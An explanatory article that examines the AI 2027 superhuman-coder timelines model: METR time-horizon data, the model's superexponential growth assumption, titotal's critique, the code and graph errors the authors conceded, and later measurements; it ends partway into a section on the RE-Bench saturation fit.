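# Is the AI 2027 timelines model methodologically sound? titotal's critique and the authors' replies

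## What the forecast predicted and how it was calculated

*AI 2027* is a scenario of fast progress in artificial intelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company month by month as AI takes over first its programming and then its research. It has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race on. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

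The story's pivotal event comes in March 2027, when the company gets an AI that can do all of its coding. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic argue for this early date in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which describes a computer simulation of when such an AI might arrive. Jurkovic, of Harvard University, also worked at METR, the organisation whose data the simulation extrapolates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued that the simulation was unsound in its growth curve, parameters and code, and the two sides have disagreed about it since.

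The simulation forecasts one milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). A company has an SC when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 copies. The tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which experiments to run. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading company would have an SC internally, which may be months before the public sees it. They assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption.

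### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests what AI models can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues proposed grading an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the time a skilled human needs for them. They assembled 170 tasks, the shortest of which take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven eight-hour tasks come from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering.

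Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.) Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p is the AI's probability of success, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve to each AI's results gives its h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, and in METR's data it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

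The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Across all the models, it doubled about every seven months, and the 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth since 2024 might be faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work unattended. The scale is based on how long tasks took people who were new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers to make repairs to METR's own software.

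The measurements are also rough. METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, and warned that the logistic fit tends to push 80% horizons down. A factor of two shifts a forecast of this kind by only one doubling, or a few months. A bigger worry is that doublings may not all be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The AI 2027 simulation starts at 15 minutes, within the range where difficulty barely rises, and ends at hundreds or thousands of hours, where METR has no tasks.

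### Method 1: time horizon extension

The simpler of the two methods extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon an SC would need. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the best model METR had measured at the time.

The two forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon an AI needs to qualify as an SC. Lifland thought an SC must handle real projects that take the best humans six months. Because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human times are slower than an expert's, he raised the requirement on METR's scale to 10 years, with an 80% interval (the range he thought 80% likely to contain the right value) from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. He pointed out that METR's own human testers reach a horizon of only about 90 minutes on the same scale, so an AI with a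 one-month horizon might already automate much of the work. These figures all refer to working time, with 2,000 hours in a year. Lifland's requirement is a little over 16 doublings from 15 minutes, and Jurkovic's is about 10.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9 months. This is a compromise between seven months for the long-term trend, 3.5 months for the few models since 2024, and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark.

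Then comes the type of growth. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The choice matters a great deal, as one can check by plugging in the central values:

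| Growth type | Months to Lifland's target | Months to Jurkovic's target |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 | 45 |
| Superexponential | 37 | 29 |
| Subexponential | 168 | 72 |

Lifland's target is some eighty times longer than Jurkovic's. If growth is superexponential, that costs only eight extra months.

The forecasters added about four months to this total (interval 0.5 to 30) for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as an SC. They then shortened the total, because AI that helps with research brings better AI sooner. They measured the remaining progress in months at the 2024 rate, and the simulation works through it day by day at a rising pace. The progress multiplier is how many times faster research on algorithms advances because of AI help. It starts near 1.1 and climbs to a central value of 8.5 for Lifland or 5.5 for Jurkovic when the SC arrives, though an error in the code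 made it rise too early. Only half of AI progress gets this boost, since the other half comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 3 doubles the overall pace. Finally, they subtracted about a month because companies have better models in-house than the ones METR can test.

The forecast is the spread of arrival dates over many simulation runs. In each run, the program draws a value for most of the parameters from a skewed bell curve (a lognormal distribution), picks a growth type according to the stated odds and computes an arrival date. In the April version, every run used the same 15-minute starting time horizon and, when growth was superexponential, the same 10% reduction in each successive doubling time.

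Lifland's median was August 2027, 28 months after publication. That is sooner than any figure in the table above, which gives some idea of how much the research speed-up shortens the forecast.

### Method 2: benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method because he preferred to estimate the differences between METR's tasks and real work one by one. The first method required him to account for all of them with a single, very long time horizon.

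The forecast starts from the date when AI "saturates" RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the benchmark's seven tasks and defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would score. The median human scores 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. A curve fitted to past scores gave a saturation date in 2026, but the forecasters entered their own dates. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch used one from September 2025 to January 2031.

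From there the simulation runs a shorter version of method 1. An AI that saturates RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, measured this time against top experts, and would have to progress to projects of a few weeks. Six more gaps follow, and the forecasters estimated each in months of progress at the 2024 rate. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Stage | What the AI must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
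|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
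| Specialization | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

Some of these numbers are based partly on data, such as the falling price of running a model of a given ability. Others are almost pure judgement, as Lifland and Jurkovic openly said. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that removing RE-Bench's automatic scoring would set AI back 1 to 18 months. He guessed that this step was 5 to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to check, and that earlier stages would already have covered 50 to 90% of that distance. He then asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the guesses, and thought its answer of 0.8 to 45 months was about right.

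The simulation adds up the stages and applies the research speed-up. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029 and the growth of the human research effort from about 2028, on the assumption that investment cannot keep rising at the present rate without an SC.

FutureSearch accepted this framework, but its medians for the six gaps after the time horizon stage sum to about 62 months, against 24.5 for Lifland and 16.6 for Jurkovic. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the difference in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027*. The largest disagreement was over feedback. He argued that if a task takes a human six months, the researchers building an AI to do it will need about that long to produce examples or check its output, so development can hardly go much faster. He also doubted that very large codebases differ from small ones only in size, and he expected the cost of running models to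 fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic had relied on an estimate of fiftyfold.

### The April 2025 results

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Method 2 | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

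These years are medians, meaning the forecaster thought an SC as likely to come before that year as after it. The year in the scenario's title is the mode, or single most likely year. The mode comes well before the median because an SC could not arrive before the forecast began but might take many decades, so the distribution rises quickly and then trails off to the right. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project's plain-language account of the model, gives the method 2 medians in a footnote as October 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's most likely year was 2027 under method 2 and 2026 under method 1.

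The bottom row of the table shows the dates after each forecaster adjusted the model's output by hand to allow for what the simulation leaves out, such as wars, regulation and company setbacks. All three moved the date later. Lifland, who wrote much of the model, had a personal median three years after the scenario's date. Kokotajlo and colleagues had said in a footnote on the first page that their medians were somewhat later than the scenario, and they repeated this in a more prominent note in November 2025.

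### The exchange with titotal

AI 2027's website offered $100 for finding any error and at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario. In May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland revised the model, and his predicted dates moved later. The new version did not appear on the website until June, when most of titotal's critique was written.

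titotal (2025) posted *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* on 19 June, after Lifland had read a draft for factual errors. Lifland answered within five hours, for himself and Kokotajlo, conceding several mistakes and awarding titotal $500. The full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December 2025, shortly before the group replaced the model altogether. It mentions that Johnson received $500 as well.

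titotal's verdict was that the model had neither a strong conceptual justification nor any real validation against data, and that nobody should treat it as rigorous research or plan their life around it. Lifland and Kokotajlo held that the errors, though real, did not make the model bad, and that an SC by the end of 2027 had been a serious possibility when they published.

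## Should time horizons grow faster than exponentially?

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve, on which the early dates depend heavily. Lifland himself allowed that without it an SC by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still more than 10% likely.

### How the horizon becomes infinite

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction a less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

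T + T(1 − a) + … + T(1 − a)^(n−1) = T · (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

As the number of doublings n rises, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T/a. With the model's central values, T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the model's time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029.

Lifland and Jurkovic described the rule in words. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal turned it into an equation for the horizon after t months, starting from H₀:

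H(t) = H₀ · (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With a = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. After time T/a, the term in brackets is negative, so the formula gives a complex number for the horizon in 2030. titotal conceded that this alone does not rule the formula out, since the simulation stops using it once an AI meets the superhuman coder (SC) requirement.

Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months, or 250 working hours, is 1,000 times the starting 15 minutes, so reaching it takes about 10 doublings. On the curve, these take 45 × (1 − 0.9^10), or 29 months, compared with 45 at a constant pace. Lifland's requirement of ten years takes about six more doublings, but these add only 8 months, compared with 28 at a constant pace, because a doubling takes about 25 days by the ten-year mark. People who accept the curve can therefore disagree widely about what an SC must be able to do and still roughly agree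 on the date.

The simulation also applies the research speed-up in every run, so even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. The superexponential curve therefore needs some justification other than AI helping with research.

### titotal's objections

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. Reaching the ten-year requirement takes 51 months if a is 5% and 28 months if it is 15%. Yet every run in April used exactly 10%, and the write-up didn't explain why. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland called the choice crude and said 0.9 had seemed roughly reasonable. The May 2025 version sampled a from a range, which titotal considered an improvement.

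More strangely, T/a contains neither the starting horizon nor the SC requirement. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that this test changes one input without changing another that should change with it. They think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, not on the date. An AI with a far shorter horizon would be much earlier on the same curve, where doublings are slow, so one should shift the whole curve to the right. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and if one runs the 10% rule backwards, those doublings take about 160 years. The absurd result therefore does come from the test. But the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends entirely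 on T, which the forecasters estimated from a few recent models, and a, which they guessed.

titotal also thought the arguments for the curve were thin. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them: reportedly seven months for GPT-4 and one for Grok 3. But a shrinking delay makes public progress look faster than the underlying progress, so this counts against a speed-up, and Lifland withdrew it. They had also cited METR's faster doublings since 2024. Those could equally mark a switch to a faster exponential, or a one-off gain from training AIs to act as agents, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later agreed that the evidence was weak.

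The remaining claim was that later doublings are easier. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one hour to a week. titotal agreed that this fits the 10% rule, since each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9^6 is about a half, but doubted it was true. titotal argued that an amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience, and that AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

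### The authors' fuller case

In December 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that their thinking had been underdeveloped when they published, but they had become more confident that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. On AXRP, Lifland put the probability at 90%, with a wide range for the parameter a.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's main argument relies on measuring a task's length by how long it takes people, however hard the task is in itself. An AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length might succeed more often as tasks get longer, or its success rate might fall but level off above 80%. Either way, its success rate never drops to 80%, so its 80% time horizon is infinite. If a finite amount of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because steady doubling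 would never make it infinite. They thought it possible but less likely that the success rate would keep falling as tasks get longer and pass 80% at some enormous length.

Lifland applied the idea to a hypothetical human coder sped up 100 times, who could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coder can recognise a success, and both assumptions are doubtful for a year-long project with vague goals.

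They also argued that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires learning many unrelated pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires getting better at planning, splitting up work and catching mistakes. Those skills help with every long task, and at many points within each one.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a related reason in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra observes that people can hardly split an hour's debugging among themselves, but they routinely split a month's project. An AI that reliably manages 80-hour tasks might then handle projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

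### Do the premises hold?

Some critics treat a task's length as a proxy for its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps. On that reading, every AI has some limit, so an infinite horizon makes no sense. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that horizons might stay finite on such a scale, but they have not found a precise way to define it, and METR measures task length by how long humans take.

However, METR's scale is only partly relative to humans. METR grades an AI on how often it succeeds, regardless of how often people do, and takes human times only from successful attempts. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, who worked at METR at the time, gave the example of a kind of task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour and that an AI completes 30% of the time. The AI's 50% horizon is below an hour, although it far outdoes people. An AI could therefore surpass humans at everything and still have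 a finite horizon on METR's chart. Lifland avoids this problem by assuming that the human always finishes eventually. He also requires the AI to be as efficient as a human, which METR does not.

If AI is improving at long tasks in particular, the curve of success against task length should flatten from one model to the next. Lifland expects this but said it might not be happening yet. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* said the slope for Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the human one, but called the trend quite noisy. Nguyen and Fithian found that one slope shared by all AIs predicts METR's results better than a separate slope for each, on 11 of 12 measures. This is evidence against strong flattening, though the shared slope may predict better only because it is less sensitive to noise.

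A bigger gap in the argument is that even if time horizons eventually become infinite, that does not determine when growth becomes faster than exponential. Lifland reasonably thinks an abrupt switch from exponential growth to a vertical line would be odd, but a gradual bend could start at one-year tasks as easily as at 15-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Over the rest of METR's range, each doubling is therefore about as hard as the last. If doublings do get easier, they probably do so beyond the data. The flat stretch may also explain some of the speed-up around 2024, when the best models' horizons were crossing it.

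The curve is even harder to believe at its far end. titotal calculated that AI would go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks on this curve, and asked what could cause this, since developers would gain little new data or computing power in that time.

### Starting the bend later

The May 2025 version allowed superexponential growth to start later. Lifland kept a 25% chance of superexponential growth from the start and a 10% chance of subexponential growth. In the other 65% of runs, growth was exponential up to a randomly chosen horizon and superexponential after that. One possible threshold was 7.5 hours. With April's central values, starting superexponential growth at that point increases the time needed to reach a ten-year horizon from 37 months to about 54.

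titotal could not see the reason for this shape. Faster doublings in METR's recent data could no longer support it, because in these runs growth was still exponential at present. Lifland answered that the case for superexponential growth is much stronger at long horizons: going from 100 years to 1,000 seems easier than going from 1 day to 10, while for 1 week to 10 he was unsure. The delayed curve does match his argument better than the April one. It also puts the crucial assumption where no data can yet test it.

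Lifland later estimated how hard doublings would be at various time horizons, without knowing what his answers implied for a. His answers suggested that strong superexponential growth would begin at horizons between weeks and months, and that the original formula was too aggressive at short horizons. He found no comparably simple formula that fitted better, so the December 2025 model kept the original, with a median reduction of 8% per doubling.

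### Six curves through the same data

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the superexponential formula, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4%. In the other, which titotal named "quadexp", the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic in time, so that doublings keep getting faster but the horizon never becomes infinite. The two fitted the past about equally well. For 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and quadexp a few months.

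Lifland agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but found quadexp less plausible. titotal went on to draw six futures, endorsing none of them, with the dates at which each meets the two SC requirements:

| Curve | Assumption | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's central values, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
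| New normal | Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Doublings speed up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR trend | Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

### What METR has measured since

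GPT-5 came out in August 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, where the previous best was 20 minutes. The 80% result was close to both the exponential and the superexponential curves, because with the model's central values, four months of growth raises the horizon from 15 minutes to 28 on either one. A reader called the result strong evidence against the superexponential because AI 2027's published graph showed four hours by the end of the year, but that graph did not come from the model.

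The doubling time for time horizons has been getting shorter. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons* uses the new estimates to put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It treats the speedup as a temporary effect of scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and forecasts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027.

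Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. In January, Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year; by March she expected more than 100. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, far wider than the 12% gap between the timelines model's exponential and superexponential curves at that point. The task suite was nearly saturated, since Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Human completion times were also more often guesses for long tasks than for short ones.

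METR's newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. However, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AIs designed for them were useful, which fits poorly with the idea that skill at long tasks generalises widely.

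Two of titotal's six curves now look too fast. The hyperexponential and AI 2027's superexponential, with its research speed-up, both projected that by mid-2026 AI would meet Jurkovic's requirement of 250-hour tasks at 80% reliability. METR's long-run trend was too slow, and the measured pace is closest to the "new normal" curve.

That does not mean growth is exponential, because the exponential and superexponential curves predict nearly the same 80% horizon for mid-November 2026. An exponential that starts at 15 minutes in April 2025 and doubles every 3.6 months gives 10.7 hours, and April's superexponential, without the research speed-up, gives 10.5. If GPT-6 Astra's work week is a 50% horizon, and METR's usual ratio of four to six between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, its 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, below both predictions. But the superexponential reaches Lifland's ten-year requirement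 in spring 2028, while the exponential doesn't reach it until early 2030.

The growth rate of time horizons is at least better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

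A clear upward bend in time horizons would not settle the question, because AI's help with research could produce one on its own. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably explains most of the gain. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states.

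Results from the old task suite could not distinguish exponential from superexponential growth, and the longer tasks in the new suite will help only if they are long enough. By September 2027, an exponential curve with a 3.6-month doubling time would reach an 80% horizon of about 70 hours, while April's superexponential curve would reach about 250 hours. METR could detect a gap of that size, but only if it had tasks that take people months and reliable measurements of how long people need to complete them.

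## Errors in the code, the graph and the benchmark step

How time horizons grow is largely a matter of judgement, but titotal also found plain mistakes. The mistake that most affected the predicted date was in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up AI research.

### The progress multiplier

Let P be the number of months of progress, at the 2024 rate, that a run needs to reach a superhuman coder (SC). Once p of them are done, the progress multiplier in the April code is

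V = m₀ · (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

Here m₀ is the multiplier at the start, about 1.1, and m₁ is the multiplier when the SC arrives, 8.5 in Lifland's central estimate. Only half of progress gets this boost, so each calendar day adds (V + 1)/2 days of progress, which is 1.05 on the first day. This progress raises V, so the next day adds slightly more, and the last day adds 4.75 days of progress.

titotal therefore objected to calling any of the runs exponential. A doubling that needs 4.5 months of progress takes 4.3 calendar months at the start of the simulation and less than one at the end. Lifland and Jurkovic have since added a note that their growth types describe the trend before the research speed-up.

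Nothing in the formula is specific to 2025, so it should also work for earlier years. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal ran it backwards with Jurkovic's central values and got an overall pace for 2022 of about 0.6 times the 2024 rate. That requires a multiplier far below 1, where 1 means no help from AI, so the model implied that AI had slowed research before researchers had much use for it. It also implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 sped up work on algorithms by 3 to 30%.

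titotal thought the forecasters had chosen 1.1 to match that estimate without noticing that the formula also fixes the multiplier for every earlier date. For it to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier for an SC would have to be 1.17, which is hardly any speed-up at all.

A reader suggested a simple repair in the comments on *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*: treat progress as a human part plus an AI part, and let only the AI part grow exponentially. Going backwards, the AI part then shrinks to nothing and the human part remains. In his first reply, in June 2025, Lifland said that he had not looked deeply into this objection and that the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable. By December he had found that the code did not do what he had intended, which was the same thing the reader had proposed:

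V = 1 + (m₀ − 1) · ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^(p/P)

Halfway to the SC, the April code gives a multiplier of 3.06, while this formula gives 1.87. A run that needs 60 months of progress, roughly the median requirement in method 1, reaches the SC in about 31 calendar months with the error and 39 without it. These figures ignore the slowdown in investment that the simulation adds later. In the full simulation, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the correction alone delays the median SC date by nine months.

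Lifland admitted that he could not prove his original intention from the write-up. In it, he and Jurkovic had written that the rate of progress rises exponentially from its starting value to its final one, which describes the faulty code fairly well. The best evidence for his account is that the code stores each multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which would be odd if he had meant to use the April formula. Either way, that formula was wrong, because a multiplier below 1 makes no sense.

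A smaller flaw remained in the simulation, which counted some of the speedup from AI twice. It applied the 1.1 multiplier to the 2024 rate of progress, but the forecasters later estimated that AI was already speeding up research by 3 to 8% that year.

### What the backcasts show

A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. To test the corrected multiplier, Lifland and Kokotajlo collected six people's estimates of how much earlier AIs had sped up research. The corrected curve roughly matched them. This is a weak test because the estimates were guesses, and the six people were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the AI Futures Project. Better data may be hard to get. Daniel Filan said on AXRP that METR could no longer really measure the speed-up because nobody wants to give up AI for the comparison.

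titotal backcast the model's time horizon curves and compared them with METR's historical data. The superexponential curve, with the research speed-up included, missed the data badly, while the exponential curve came closer but still didn't fit well. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the same result with Lifland's parameters, but when they corrected the multiplier, the superexponential curve came closer than the exponential one.

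One can see why by tracing the curves back to GPT-2 in February 2019. METR put its 50% horizon at two seconds, and the usual ratio between the two horizons then implies an 80% horizon of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A rough calculation with Lifland's central values gives:

| Growth type | GPT-2's 80% horizon, April code | GPT-2's 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.2 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
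| Superexponential | 7 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

The exponential runs use a doubling time of 4.5 months, much shorter than the seven months METR found for the whole period, so they should fall too fast when projected backwards. The April code wrongly slowed past research, which happened to cancel much of this effect. Without that error, the exponential curve misses the earliest three points by a wide margin, though it fits the points since 2024 better than before. The error made the superexponential curve fall too slowly, because that curve's doublings already get longer going back and the error stretched them further.

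Lifland and Kokotajlo said the good superexponential fit was in significant part luck, because they had not run a backcast before publishing. They also cautioned against reading too much into backcasts, because the measurements are few and noisy and METR's series joins three sets of tasks with different properties. The points before GPT-3.5 come from very short tasks that differ in kind from the later ones, and it seemed wrong to them to assign GPT-3 an 80% horizon of two seconds when its real value was essentially zero. On AXRP, Lifland added that his belief in superexponential growth does not depend much on past data, so he felt it might be "cheating" to tune the curve to them, though he gives the fit some weight.

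These are fair reasons not to choose a growth curve by backcast, but poor reasons to skip the backcast altogether. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that they would have noticed the bug if they had run one, which would have kept a nine-month error out of the published forecast.

### The graph that did not come from the model

The AI 2027 website included a graph to explain why the scenario had an SC in early 2027. It plotted METR's measurements and a curve rising steeply through them. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph as new AIs came out. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo wrote that a new result was consistent with the curve, but warned that it was far too early to tell.

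titotal spent several weeks asking the team about this curve, and Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced it. The caption said each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood at 30 minutes instead of 15. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were missing, which made the fit look better. The team told titotal that it had left them out because their horizons were too short to mean anything, and titotal asked why GPT-3's two seconds should be meaningless when GPT-3.5's eight seconds were not.

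The curve didn't match its caption either. titotal noticed that going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half and the next doubling only about a year, a much bigger drop than 15%. Lifland and Kokotajlo found the cause long afterwards. Their code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, when it should have done so for each doubling of the horizon itself. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so only a few such steps fit between eight seconds and several years.

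Lifland explained in the comments on *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that he had drawn a simplified curve that reached an SC at about the scenario's date. The 15% was a crude way to include the research speed-up. He had meant to replace the curve with a real run of the simulation but ran out of time before the deadline. Kokotajlo said that extracting a run would have been annoying and that the approximation had seemed good enough given the enormous uncertainty. The commenter who had asked about the graph called it deceptive and worried that the mathematics made the story more credible even though it had produced neither the story nor the graph.

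Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reach an SC in March 2027 and found that it lay at their outer edge. The curve rose faster than those runs in 2025 and met them again at the start of 2027. With the logarithm error fixed, it was still on the fast side but fairly typical of those runs.

Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the bug and for not labelling the curve clearly, and they put a revised graph with real runs on the website. But they thought titotal overrated the problem, and argued that the mistake had understated their case. The real runs predicted shorter horizons for 2025 than the curve did, so an AI that landed on the curve was ahead of the model's predictions. This argument holds for new results, but it doesn't answer titotal's other complaint, that people would take the curve's fit to past data as evidence for the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo also agreed that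 the 2025 results were better evidence about how fast horizons were doubling than about whether the doubling was speeding up. None of this affected the forecast dates, because the simulation never used the graph.

### A fitted curve that the simulation did not use

Method 2 starts from the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that date by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to past scores. Such a curve levels off at a ceiling, which is very hard to estimate from early data. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and fitted the curve's other parameters.

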